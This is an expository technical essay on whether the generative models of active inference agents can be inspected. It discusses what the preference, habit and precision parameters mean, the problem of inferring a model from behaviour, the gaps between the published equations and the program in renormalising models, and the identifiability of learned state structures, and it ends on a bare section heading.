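Preferences raise a further problem, because C is only one of the quantities that determine what an agent does. The letter's meaning also varies between papers. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues use a capital C for the prior over paths, meaning the ways a hidden state can change, and a lowercase c for preferences. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), C(u) is a cost for departing from prior experience.

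Habits act separately from preferences. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* describes the prior over policies (E in the discrete agents here) as favouring certain policies "independent of their predicted outcomes". A two-arm agent with a flat C and an E that gives the left arm 0.85 would go left with probability 0.85 after a left cue, exactly like the reward-seeking agent. It would also go left with probability 0.85 after a right cue, because it has no preference for the reward.

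A habit can also look like curiosity. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) simulates an agent that can ask for a hint before choosing an arm. When the agent believes that the arms are changing quickly, it switches to a set of parameters that Poschl describes as an information-seeking strategy. Much of that set's bias towards hints comes from the habit term E, which is 3.0 for hints and zero for the other actions on a logarithmic scale. This multiplies the odds of asking by about 20 against an otherwise equal action, regardless of how much the hint would reveal.

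Genuine information-seeking doesn't depend on C either. In the T-maze of Wilson and colleagues, the agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't see that the cue will later help it find the cheese. It visits the cue because the cue yields one bit of information and the arms yield none. It would do this even if it had no preference between cheese and shock, though an observer would say that it wanted the cheese and went to find out where it was. In a task that Friston, Da Costa and colleagues simulate, an agent must name the right colour after looking at three balls one at a time. After it has found and chosen the answer, it still looks at the last ball, whose colour can't affect the answer.

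Precision also affects the choice, and in the two-arm agent a higher γ can make up exactly for milder preferences.

*Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) describes prior preferences, C, as the distribution that the agent wants its observations to come from, so even taken alone, C doesn't mean "prefers reward". The two-arm agent therefore scored an arm at 0 when it was 90 per cent confident of the reward there, and at ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, a worse score, when it was certain.

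With two arms, this did not change which one the agent favoured, but adding a third arm that always gives a reward can expose it. After a left cue, the original agent with its precision raised to 16 would choose the left arm 84 per cent of the time and the guaranteed reward only 16 per cent of the time. It would favour any arm over the guaranteed reward if it was more than about 74 per cent sure of that arm but not certain.

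"It wants to be rewarded nine times in ten" is still the wrong description. Suppose the agent knows that the reward is on the left, but the dispenser there fails one time in ten. The expected outcomes are again 0.9 and 0.1, so risk is zero, but the failures are unpredictable even when the state is known, which gives the arm an ambiguity of 0.325. The guaranteed reward, at 0.105, is now the better choice. In the other form of expected free energy, the agent likes the reward and also values learning where it is. When it doesn't know the location, the left arm's expected preference is 0.22 lower than the guaranteed reward's, but choosing that arm provides 0.325 in information. The faulty dispenser has the same 0.22 disadvantage and provides no information.

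Sharper preferences bring C closer to what we ordinarily mean by wanting. With C at 0.99, the guaranteed reward scores 0.01, and the left arm, at 90 per cent confidence, scores 0.14. Designers don't always set C so sharply. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues give the relative log probabilities of no feedback, correct feedback and incorrect feedback as 0, 2 and −6. Although these values look like points in a game, they define a distribution of about 12 per cent, 88 per cent and 0.03 per cent, so even guaranteed correct feedback differs slightly from the target distribution.

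### Does the model encode intention?

Wilson and colleagues make a stronger claim about goals in their 2026 paper on phenotyping agency. They start from the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that an action is intentional if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it. They argue that in active inference, posterior beliefs serve as the beliefs and prior preferences as the desires. An agent can represent that it is in one situation while preferring an outcome it has not yet reached, and this difference drives its choice. They conclude that intentionality is "formally encoded" in the generative model, and that rationality is "guaranteed" given that model.

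They conclude that when an agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause must be misspecified beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect model assumptions, not its decision mechanism, which always minimises expected free energy. This gives an inspector a short list of places to look.

The list is complete only if the program does exactly what the theory describes. The radio agent of Basaran and colleagues counted one entropy twice in its printed score, and an inspector who assumed the mechanism was correct would look for the source of any odd choice in the agent's beliefs and preferences. Approximate inference can also produce poor beliefs even when the model is correct. An agent that draws its actions at random from the policy probabilities will sometimes take an unlikely one, as the two-arm agent did 15 per cent of the time.

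The inspector can't tell from the list which item is at fault, either. The rain agent might carry an umbrella on a dry day because the neighbour's sprinkler has run. Its arrays show a belief in rain of 0.94 and a preference for staying dry, and the choice follows from them. To learn that the belief is misspecified, somebody has to check the weather.

The label "agency" also needs checking. Wilson and colleagues measure agency as empowerment, the largest amount of information an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. In their maze, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit at the start, which they call intermediate agency, 0 once it has entered an arm (low agency), and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits after it has visited the cue (high agency). They suggest that highly agentic systems need governance that works through their preferences, while systems with zero empowerment respond only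 to physical constraints. But all three scores come from the same agent, with the same model, at different points in a single maze.

The score also depends on how the designer divides up the observations. Wilson and colleagues point out that the standard pymdp version of the maze splits observations into position, reward and context, which combine into 24 distinct observations. Each action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. They recommend computing it over only the relevant observations, and suggest using those the agent has preferences about. That may be sensible, but it makes the amount of agency in the maze depend on a modelling choice. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* extends McDermott's complaint to benchmarks that researchers name after the skills they hope to test, and the complaint applies here too.

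### Running on a model and being described by one

An engineer who inspects a hand-built agent finds in its memory the one C and one D that the program uses. A scientist who observes an animal, a person or a neural network has only its behaviour and must look for a model that would produce it. Wilson and colleagues move from the first situation to the second when they propose to phenotype the agency of any AI system, "active inference-based or otherwise". They take the method from computational psychiatry, in which researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's symptoms and then ask which of its parameters explain them.

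Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, shows why that step is difficult. It concerns decision rules, which turn evidence into choices. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. The theorem implies that, with finitely many states and a given loss function (a table of how bad each choice is in each state), every admissible rule is optimal under some prior belief. An observer who assumes a different loss function will usually find that a different prior explains the same rule.

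Suppose a fire alarm rings whenever its smoke reading is more likely with a fire than without one. This is the best rule for an agent that gives fire a prior probability of 1 per cent and treats a missed fire as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1. It is also the best rule for an agent that gives fire a prior probability of 50 per cent and treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Both agents ring the alarm on the same readings, but after a reading three times as likely with a fire as without, the first gives fire a probability of 0.03 and the second gives it 0.75.

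An observer can't tell these two apart by watching them ring. If they were active inference agents, giving them the option of checking the kitchen first might distinguish them, because expected information gain depends on beliefs and not on preferences (C). But the observer would also have to know their precisions and habits, which affect the same choices.

Grimbly and colleagues met this problem in their foraging agent. An agent can respond to thirst by making its thirst signal more reliable, at the expense of the other signals, or by strengthening its preference for water. On the original eleven maps, the baseline agent survived for 56 per cent of an episode on average. More reliable signals raised this to 83 per cent and stronger preferences to 67 per cent, though the second gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On 72 further maps, both changes improved average survival. Grimbly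 and colleagues conclude that fitting models to behaviour can't show which mechanism an animal uses, because both can produce the same survival. They compared two mechanisms they built and don't claim to have tested identifiability formally.

Poschl's attempt to recover parameters from choices shows how much a fit has to assume. He generated choices from three kinds of active inference agent and fitted all three models to each set. For the agent that switches between two profiles, the correct model fitted clearly better, scoring 73 on a measure that balances fit against complexity, where lower is better, compared with 162 and 181 for the two simpler models. Poschl treated A, B and D as known, though, and centred the preference and habit scores on zero, because adding the same constant to all of them would leave every choice unchanged. Even then, swapping the names of the two profiles leaves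 the fit unchanged.

He also reports that the fitted profiles can converge to similar precisions, and he suggests that adaptation in this task works mainly through the prior over policies. The simulated agent had precisions of 2 and 4 in its two profiles, and anyone reading its code would have seen that both the precision and the prior over policies changed.

### Testing a label by intervention

Proponents have a good reply to most of these doubts. Wilson and colleagues require an agent's internal states to cause its actions, and people can test this by changing the states. A label is then a hypothesis about a variable, and an explicit model makes that variable easy to find.

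The easiest intervention is to overwrite a belief and see whether the action changes as the label predicts. This shows that the program uses the variable, but it can't justify the name, since the agent would react the same way if its state "rained" were renamed "Tuesday". To justify the name, an engineer has to change the thing in the world that it refers to, hold the other likely causes fixed, and check that the belief changes to match. This test gives the following averages for the rain agent that has learned its prior in a garden with a sprinkler, assuming that the sprinkler adds nothing on a day when it has already rained.

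| What the engineer arranges | Average belief in "rained" |
|---|---|
| Rain, sprinkler off | 0.86 |
| No rain, sprinkler on | 0.86 |
| Rain, sprinkler on | 0.86 |
| No rain, sprinkler off | 0.23 |

The second row shows that the label is wrong. But the engineer had to think of the sprinkler before running the test, and nothing in the model would have suggested it, because the model does not include a sprinkler. An engineer who compared only rainy days with dry days when the sprinkler was off would have found a large difference and kept the label.

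Preferences need a different kind of test, in which the engineer switches off the other influences on choice one at a time. If both arms lead to identical outcomes, any remaining bias toward one arm comes from E, the agent's habits. If C, which encodes its preferences, is flat, only habit and the search for information influence the choice. If the agent already knows the state, it has nothing to learn about it, so a choice between a certain reward and a likely one shows whether "prefers reward" is a fair description of C.

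Grimbly and colleagues ran a careful test, comparing the same agent with neither change, each change alone, and both. They also tried sharpening the signals only in the agent's model, not in its body, and survival still rose on the six maps they tried. When they replaced the agent's estimates of its needs with the true levels, survival under the preference rule stayed the same on every original map, so errors in the agent's beliefs didn't cause that result.

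They also found that measurements from one set of maps may not carry over to another. On the original maps, sharper signals made the agent's beliefs more certain, and stronger preferences kept its most urgent need further from the lethal limit, so each seemed to have its own distinct effect. On the 72 new maps, stronger preferences also made beliefs less certain, and sharper signals slightly reduced the distance from the limit. The original results had suggested that stronger preferences help when the agent is struggling and hurt when it is coping, because they overcommit it to one need. On the new maps, the benefit was largest on the easiest layouts and absent on the hardest, so an inspector who had read the preference rule correctly would still have been wrong about when it helps.

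Reading the rule can also reveal something that these runs would not. When the agent's estimates of hunger and thirst are both critical, the published formula gives food, water and an empty tile a preference score of −500 each but leaves poison at −4. Taken literally, this means an agent close to dying of both hunger and thirst would prefer poison to anything else. Each map has one food tile, one water tile and no poison, and Grimbly and colleagues report that the two needs never became critical together.

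## Can people still inspect the model when it has very many states?

Even a model with perfect labels can be too big to read. Each of an agent's arrays needs an entry for every combination of the states it relates, so the number of entries multiplies with each added variable. Suppose a delivery robot tracks its position, battery and load, as well as the traffic and weather, with 20 states for each. An engineer can name all 100 states in an afternoon, but they form 3.2 million combinations.

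| What the model has to cover | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of five factors with 20 states each | 20⁵ | 3,200,000 |
| Transitions of one 1,000-state factor under 10 actions | 1,000 × 1,000 × 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Policies of 10 steps with 4 actions | 4¹⁰ | 1,048,576 |
| A 10-level outcome that depends on all five factors | 10 × 20⁵ | 32,000,000 |
| A 10-level outcome that depends on two of them | 10 × 20² | 4,000 |

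Proponents of active inference, including Karl Friston and Lancelot Da Costa, acknowledge in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea et al., 2026) that the states, transitions and policies of a flat model, one without a hierarchy, "quickly become too numerous to understand or use directly".

The last two rows of the table show how much a sparse factor graph reduces the number of entries to check. A reader who checked one entry a second without a break would need about 370 days for the outcome that depends on all five factors and 67 minutes for the one that depends on two. A sparse graph also reduces the number of entries needed for a single prediction, which matters for simulatability. To update a belief after one observation, the reader needs only that observation's row of the array, which has 3.2 million entries in the dense case and 400 in the sparse one.

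The number of entries can also overstate how much a person has to inspect. If each of the 10 actions leads from each of the 1,000 states to exactly one other state, 10,000 arrows describe all ten million entries. If the states are places along a corridor and an action moves the agent one place, a single line of code can describe them.

Policies are harder to reduce to a readable number. Each first action begins 4⁹ = 262,144 of the million policies, so explaining why the agent went left means examining a sum of 262,144 terms. When precision is high, a few policies often account for most of that sum, but a reader has to check that they do.

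### Sparse models with dense beliefs

A sparse model can still produce beliefs in which everything depends on everything else. Suppose the rain agent's designer adds the neighbour's sprinkler to the model as a second hidden state, which is on with probability 0.5 whether or not it rains. Humid air is equally likely with rain, the sprinkler or both, and the other numbers stay as they were. Before the agent observes the air, learning whether the sprinkler was on would not change its belief in rain. After it observes humid air, that belief is 0.375. It then rises to 0.75 if the agent learns that the sprinkler was off, and falls to 0.25 if it learns that the sprinkler was on. Observing humid air, their common effect, makes the agent's beliefs about rain and the sprinkler depend on each other, even though the designer put no link between the two in the model. Researchers call this pattern explaining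 away.

Suppose a robot's model has five state factors with 20 levels each, and each of the ten pairs of factors has its own 10-level outcome. The model then has only 40,000 likelihood entries. But once the robot has observed all ten outcomes, each factor can depend on every other, so computing the exact belief about one factor generally requires summing over all 3.2 million combinations of levels.

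An agent can avoid this by keeping a separate belief about each factor, which is another use of the mean-field approximation. The robot's beliefs then fit into 100 readable numbers, but they leave out how the factors depend on each other. In the garden, the exact separate beliefs given humid air are 0.375 for rain and 0.75 for the sprinkler. Someone who treated them as independent would calculate a probability of 0.16 that neither had happened, but the model gives 0.06.

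### Explaining the conclusions of a Bayesian network

With its actions fixed, a discrete active inference model is a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with a probability table for each. Researchers have developed methods for explaining such networks since the era of medical expert systems. In *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), Lacave and Díez sort these methods by what they explain.

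Some methods explain the evidence by finding the hidden values that best account for it. In the garden example, the best explanation for humid air is that the sprinkler ran and it didn't rain, with probability 0.56. Other methods explain the model by displaying it. Lacave and Díez note that a graph becomes harder to read as it grows, so some programs group parts of it into submodels that the user can open. The program Elvira colours each link to show whether a higher value of one variable makes higher values of the other more likely.

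Methods for explaining a model's reasoning either examine one variable and its neighbours or trace whole chains from the evidence to a conclusion. Lacave and Díez think reasoning is harder to explain in Bayesian networks than in older expert systems, which tried to imitate human reasoning. Their own review includes a mistaken explanation. For a network in which colds and allergies both cause sneezing, they give "Given sneezing, cold and allergy are independent" as a sentence that a program might generate, but the two are independent only until sneezing is observed.

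*Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) proposes two strategies that suit the way people think. One traces the evidence from variable to variable and reports only whether each belief goes up or down. The other compares a few of the most probable scenarios. The garden example has only four scenarios (sprinkler alone 0.56, rain alone 0.19, both 0.19, neither 0.06), so a person can weigh them all. The robot example has 3.2 million, and the top ten may account for very little of the total probability.

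According to *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020), most explanation methods measure the impact of each piece of evidence, set a threshold for including it, separate supporting from conflicting evidence and describe the chains of reasoning. Thresholds keep explanations short, but they can leave out small pieces of evidence that matter together. For example, a threshold of 0.1 would hide twenty independent pieces of evidence that each shift the log odds by 0.09, even though their combined shift is 1.8.

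*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that works directly on the factor graph. It lists the routes from each observation to the variable in question that visit no variable twice, and estimates how far each route would shift the belief. It presents two routes together if their joint effect differs enough from the product of their separate effects. It then ranks the results and puts them into sentences. For example, in a small textbook network about lung disease, an abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely, and because the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes much more likely.

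The difficulty is that the number of routes grows quickly. Five variables that are all directly connected have 16 routes from one to another, while ten have 109,601, which form about six billion pairs. Sevilla and colleagues therefore allow a cap on route length, and in their tests they combined at most two routes at a time. They started with small networks and increased the size until the computing time became unreasonable, which gave them seven networks of 5 to 37 variables. The probabilities implied by the program's arguments differed from those of the standard algorithm by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, although the two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of at least 0.92).

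A reader might see arguments that add up to a belief of 0.65 when the network's belief is 0.75. Sevilla and colleagues describe their measure of a step's effect as purely heuristic, and a user who relied on it would be reading a separate calculation that approximates the network's own. The robot's network would also be larger than any they tested, because planning ten steps ahead with five factors takes 50 state variables before counting observations.

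### Building a hierarchy from small tables

Renormalising generative models keep every table small by stacking small models in levels. The name comes from physics, where renormalisation replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that keeps the properties of interest. Friston, Heins and colleagues introduced these models for active inference in *From pixels to planning* (2024), and Zaghw and colleagues later reconstructed the method from the equations and the program.

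The program first measures how much information each pair of variables shares over time, then groups the variables that share the most, up to a maximum group size. Finding the best groups exactly would take too long, so the program uses an approximation. For images, Friston and colleagues group neighbouring blocks of pixels instead.

Next it turns each distinct pattern within a group into a state. In an example from Zaghw and colleagues, two binary variables take the values (0,0), (0,1), (0,1), (1,1) in turn. This sequence has three distinct patterns, so the group's states are 1, 2, 2, 3.

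The program then records which state follows which. State 1 leads to state 2, but state 2 leads once to itself and once to state 3. A rule that gives each state one successor can't represent both, so the program creates a second rule. The variable that selects the rule is called a path. In some models the agent controls certain paths and plans by choosing among them.

Each group passes a summary of its state and path to the next level, usually skipping some time steps, and these summaries serve as the next level's observations. This repeats until one group covers everything. In a model with time, a state at one level therefore represents a short sequence at the level below, and a state two levels up represents a sequence of sequences.

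In the finished model, a higher state also gives each group below it a prior over its starting state, called D, and a prior over its starting path, called E. In the small agents described earlier, E represented habits, so readers of both literatures have to check which meaning applies.

Each lower group has only one parent, which keeps the tables small. A group with 20 states and a parent with 1,000 states needs a table of 20,000 entries for its starting state. Adding a second parent of the same size would increase that to 20 million. The number of states also stays manageable because the program creates states only for patterns that occur in the training data.

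In a model of still images, the single-parent rule also leaves exactly one route between any two variables, because the graph is a tree. A person can follow that route from a patch of pixels to the conclusion. Loops return when the model includes time, because a parent then influences both the starting state and the path, which together determine the next state.

### What Friston and colleagues built

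Friston and colleagues applied the method to images, video, sound and simple games.

| Material | States at the top level | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 digit classes | 95.1% classified correctly |
| Video of a dove flapping its wings | 8 events | Shown one quarter of the picture, it predicted the rest by the sixth frame |
| Video of a robin | 16 events | It predicted the bird's movements through short gaps in the video |
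| Jazz piano | 16 events, each one bar long | It synchronised with the recording almost at once |
| Simplified Pong | 233 events, each lasting 4 time steps | It never missed the ball in the example shown |
| Simplified Breakout | Not stated | It sometimes missed the ball and then recovered |

The model's structure came from 13 examples of each digit. The model was then shown 10,000 training images and learned from about a fifth of them. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent on the half of the images to which the model assigned the highest probabilities, which implies about 90.4 per cent on the other half. A low probability is therefore a useful warning sign that a reader can see. According to the text, these results come from unseen test images, but according to the plot's caption, the images come from the training set. If the caption is right, the results are weaker evidence of how well the model classifies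 new handwriting.

Friston and colleagues chose not to run benchmarks because their objective is to maximise model evidence, not performance. They also call the models "necessarily brittle" because the models don't recognise events they haven't encountered before. Zaghw and colleagues add that a finished model does not automatically gain a new state when something unfamiliar happens. An inspector would then see a belief spread over familiar states, none of which fits the event.

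### Reading the upper levels

In the digit model, a person can easily read the top level because Friston and colleagues supplied its ten class labels. The level below has 130 unnamed states, one for each training example. The model can generate the image for each state, so a reader can look through them as pictures.

The top-level events in the Pong model have no supplied names, but there are few enough of them to inspect. The game's picture has 108 locations with five possible contents each, which allows about 3 × 10⁷⁵ pictures, and the model reduces these to 233 events. Each event has at most three successors, so a diagram of the top level would have at most 699 arrows. A person could watch a four-frame clip of every event in an hour or two.

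That reader would find something closer to a catalogue of training clips than a set of concepts. The training data had 1,024 frames, or 256 stretches of four, and the program merged these into 233 events, so nearly every stretch became its own state. No single state means "the ball is heading for the left wall", and whether learned states can have meanings of that kind depends on structure learning, not on the model's size.

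The hierarchy also shortens planning. The agent identifies the events that contain a hit, works backwards through the permitted transitions, and avoids events from which no hit can be reached in time. From nearly every event, a hit is at most 16 events, or 64 time steps, away. With three possible paddle movements per step, a planner that listed every sequence of that length would have to list about 3 × 10³⁰ sequences. A person can use the diagram to check an explanation such as "It chose this event because a hit is reachable from it and not from that one."

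But an inspector would not find the Pong agent's actions and goal in the same places as in the small agents. The Pong agent has no variable for its own actions. It predicts a sequence of events that leads to a hit, and a separate step selects the paddle movements that make the prediction come true. Its goal is partly in the training data. Friston and colleagues selected the 1,024 training frames from 21,280 frames of random play, keeping only stretches that ended in a hit without a miss. They point out that the resulting model can generate only expert play, even before anyone gives it a preference. An inspector who found an empty list of preferences would wrongly conclude that the agent had no goal of hitting the ball.

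### Where the equations and the program differ

A reader who understood every level could still predict the agent's beliefs wrongly, because the published equations are not exactly what the program computes. Zaghw and colleagues found the mismatch when they translated the reference program, part of the Matlab package SPM, into Python. For example, when the agent uses an array that it is still learning, the equations average the logarithm of each probability, while the program takes the logarithm of the average probability.

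Suppose a state has counts of (1, 1) for two outcomes. The agent then considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely for the first outcome. The average of these is ½, but the average of their logarithms is lower, because probabilities near zero have very large negative logarithms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln A] = \psi(1) - \psi(2) = -1 \qquad\qquad \ln \mathbb{E}[A] = \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.693$$

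Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large inputs, so the two results get closer as the counts grow. For counts of (50, 50), the equations give −0.698 and the program gives −0.693.

Such a gap can change a belief a great deal. For example, the robot may not know whether it is in a familiar district, with counts of (50, 50) for each of ten signals, or a new one, with counts of (1, 1) for each. It starts with equal belief in both and observes all ten signals at once. In the program, every signal is equally likely in both districts, so the belief stays at 0.5. In the equations, each signal favours the familiar district by 0.302, and together they raise the belief in it to 0.95. The program's result is exact here. The equations differ because they treat the agent's beliefs about the district and about the array as independent, which penalises a state the agent knows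 little about.

The program also omits the messages that travel backwards in time, so it would not have revised the rain agent's belief about the first step. Friston and colleagues mention in a footnote that they sometimes leave these messages out, but their diagram of the model includes them.

The program also differs from the published account in two ways when it builds the hierarchy. In the published account, a model gains a state only if this lowers its expected free energy. The fast routine skips that comparison and creates a state for each new pattern, so an inspector can't assume that every state lowers expected free energy. The equations also allow uncertain summaries to pass between levels, but the routine assigns each time step to a single pattern during construction. A group that fits one pattern only slightly better than another therefore passes to the level above as a certain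 match.

In the Pong-like game, the Python version's own grouping routine matched 51 of the original Matlab program's 58 groups, but the agent's behaviour stayed the same. Zaghw and colleagues tested the rest of their translation by running both versions on the same inputs and checking that the numbers agreed to within a relative error of about one in ten million. They stress that this shows the translation is faithful to the Matlab program but does not validate the framework.

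A factor graph does not show whether the program averages before or after taking logarithms, whether it passes messages backwards, or whether it carries uncertainty from one level to the next. Two agents with the same diagram and the same arrays can therefore hold beliefs of 0.5 and 0.95 after the same observations. An auditor also needs the update rule and the counts used to compute the arrays.

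With a log of observations and beliefs, an auditor can check the rule by recomputing a belief under both formulas and seeing which result matches the logged one. The check has to use a state the agent has rarely visited, because the two formulas give almost the same answer for well-known states.

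## What can be read from a structure the agent learned for itself?

A program created the 233 events in the Pong model as it worked through the training data, and nobody named them, so a person who wants to know what event 57 means has to find out afterwards. The same is true of any agent that sets its own number of states. Each state it creates has a number and a set of probabilities, but the number doesn't indicate what the state means, because the agent makes the same predictions and choices however its states are numbered.

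### Numbers without names

This can be proved in a few lines for a discrete agent. Let R be a matrix that reorders a list of states, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity, and renumber the states in every parameter at once:

$$A' = A R^\top \qquad B'_u = R\,B_u R^\top \qquad D' = R D$$

The renumbered agent starts with the belief s′ = Rs, which is the old belief in a new order. Its predictions are

$$A's' = A R^\top R\,s = A s \qquad\qquad B'_u s' = R\,B_u R^\top R\,s = R\,(B_u s)$$

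So it expects the same observations as before, and its belief about the next state is again the old one reordered. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by a likelihood, and the two numbers move together, so the posterior belief also changes only in its order. Risk depends on the expected observations and C, which stay the same. Ambiguity is a sum over states, which has the same total in any order. Every policy therefore keeps its score and its probability. (If C ranges over states, it needs reordering too.)

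An agent with ten states behaves identically under all 3,628,800 ways of numbering them. "State 4" in one agent's log may be "state 9" in the log of a second agent that had the same experiences in another order. A list of state names made for the first agent can't be used for the second until somebody has matched their states.

The same factor appears in counts of possible structures. Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, count more than 10¹² ways to connect ten variables by arrows without loops, ignoring the variables' names. When the names matter, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, nearly 3.6 million times as many.

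Renumbering the states does little harm if each keeps its content, since a reader can still name a state from its links to observations and actions. But the data may not determine the content either. Suppose an agent learns only from humidity, half of all days are humid, and each day is independent of the others. A model with two equally common states fits these data perfectly whether the probabilities of humid air in the two states are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.4.

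Persistent weather makes the data more informative. Suppose each state lasts until the next day with probability 0.8 and the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1. The covariance between the humidity of one day and the next is then 0.096, and between days two apart it is 0.0576. Their ratio, 0.6, gives the persistence, which is the probability that a state lasts minus the probability that it changes (0.8 − 0.2). Dividing 0.096 by 0.6 gives 0.16, the square of half the gap between the two likelihoods. The gap is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, and the sign only determines which state is listed first. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, proved more generally that, for almost all parameter values, a long enough run of observations determines a model of this kind up to the numbering of its states.

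### When the variables themselves can be mixed

Models with several factors have a worse problem. Suppose a robot's world contains a door that is open or closed and a light that is on or off, each with probability one half and independently of the other. A learner could use the factors "door" and "light", or it could use "door" and "match", where "match" is true if the door is open and the light is on, or if the door is closed and the light is off. "Door" and "match" are also independent, with probability one half each, and a suitable A array makes them generate the same observations. A person who inspects the second model finds a factor they would not think to name.

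*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that this difficulty is general for real-valued variables. In any model with two or more independent hidden variables, there are infinitely many ways to recode them so that every new variable depends on every old one, yet the new variables have the same distribution as the old and the model generates the same data. Without further assumptions about the data or the model, it is therefore impossible to tell from the observations alone which version has one variable for each real feature. The paper also reports training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and finding that the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method.

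Friston and colleagues, in their 2024 white paper, expected active inference to favour variables that each track one feature. A later paper by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues gives one possible reason, a prior that favours A arrays in which states and observations share a lot of information. They write that priors of this kind underlie disentanglement in machine learning. But recoding the full hidden state one-to-one doesn't change how much information observations carry about it, and the other term of the printed prior depends only on observations. The prior therefore gives the "door and light" and "door and match" models the same score.

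Changes over time let the robot tell the two versions apart. If the door and the light each change with probability 0.1 per step, "match" changes with probability 0.9 when the door does and 0.1 otherwise. A model that gives each factor its own transitions can represent door and light but not door and match, so the data favour the readable version. This works because the designer assumed that separate things change independently.

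Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a result of this type for models in which a neural network generates the observations. The learner must also observe an extra variable, such as the time or a class label, and the hidden variables must be independent given that variable. If their distributions vary enough with it, and some technical conditions hold, the learner can recover the hidden variables, except for their order and a separate rescaling of each.

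An invented example shows why the extra variable helps. An object's position and brightness both have variance 1 by day, but the variance of brightness rises to 4 at night. A learner that uses their sum and difference (each divided by √2) fits the daytime data perfectly, because these two mixtures are independent by day. At night the mixtures have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so a model that assumes they are independent fits badly.

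Acting on the world can replace the extra variable. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023) studied hidden variables that affect one another, in the case where all the relationships are linear. One intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the model, but if even one variable is left out, some distinct models can't be told apart. Flipping a light switch can therefore help a robot identify the light variable, but the robot can't intervene on the weather. In all these results, the best outcome is a set of correct variables in an unknown order, which people still have to name.

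### Adding states and merging them

An agent that learns its structure needs a rule for when to create a state. The program for renormalising models, which Friston, Heins and colleagues introduced, creates one for each new pattern. A more tolerant rule compares how well the best existing state explains an observation with a threshold:

$$\tau = \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha$$

Here p₀(y) is the probability density of the observation y under a state that has learned nothing, and α controls how readily the agent adds states. If the best existing state scores at least τ, the agent assigns the observation to it, and otherwise it creates a new state.

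Suppose an agent sorts objects into types by width. Its one existing type has a mean of 10 pixels and a standard deviation of 1. An empty type has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and α is 0.1. An object 12 pixels wide scores −2.9, above the threshold of −5.5, so it joins the existing type. An object 14 pixels wide scores −8.9, below its threshold of −5.6, so it starts a new type. If α were 0.001, the threshold for the second object would be −10.2, and it would join the existing type. The number of types the agent learns therefore depends on α, a setting that doesn't describe the objects.

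The learned structure can also depend on the order of events. Suppose α is 0.1 and a type's mean follows the average of its members while its spread stays the same. If the widths arrive as 10, 12, 14, the second object moves the mean to 11. The third then scores −5.4 for joining that type and −5.6 for starting a new one, so all three belong to one type. If they arrive as 10, 14, 12, the agent ends up with two types.

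Merging can repair such accidents. The usual method is Bayesian model reduction, which compares a large model with a simpler version of it without going back to the data. The two versions share a likelihood and differ only in their prior over the parameters θ. If P is the prior of the large model and P̃ that of the simpler one, then

$$\frac{\tilde P(o)}{P(o)} = \int P(\theta \mid o)\,\frac{\tilde P(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

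The left side measures how much better or worse the simpler model predicts everything the agent has seen. The right side can be computed from only the two priors and the posterior the agent already has. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues describe the procedure as choosing, after the data are in, the prior closest to the posterior.

For example, an agent has learned about two streets, each starting with one count for light traffic and one for heavy. The first street had light traffic on 8 of 10 visits and the second on 7 of 10, so their counts are (9, 3) and (8, 4). Merging them adds the counts and subtracts one copy of the starting counts, so they aren't counted twice, which gives (16, 6). The merged model makes the agent's experience about twice as probable as the separate model does, so the agent merges them. If the second street had had light traffic on only 2 visits, the separate model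 would have made the agent's experience about 16 times as probable as the merged one.

A resident would still tell these two streets apart, but the agent has dropped the distinction because it didn't help to predict traffic. An inspector looking for the agent's belief about one of the streets will find no separate state for it.

### Choosing among rival structures

In their December 2025 paper, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues go further and let the agent act to find out which structure is right. Expected free energy usually counts information about the present state and the model's parameters. They add information about which of several rival models is true. The agent holds a list of hypotheses, uses Bayesian model reduction to predict how each possible observation would change their probabilities, and favours actions that would help tell them apart.

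Suppose the agent must name a colour after seeing a left ball and a right ball, and it gives equal probability to two rules, that the answer is the left ball's colour or that it is the right ball's. If both balls are red, answering teaches it nothing about the rule. If one is red and the other blue, feedback on a single answer shows which rule is correct, so the expected information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

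This kind of structure learning is easy to read, because each hypothesis is a rule that somebody could state in advance. But if the true rule is missing from the list of candidates, the agent can at best settle on one that resembles it. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues took inspiration from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player must work out, and call their method only a partial solution. They assume that the agent has already learned a model of the game and lacks only the rule for a correct answer, and that the candidate rules follow certain symmetries.

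### AXIOM: what the designers fixed and what the agent learned

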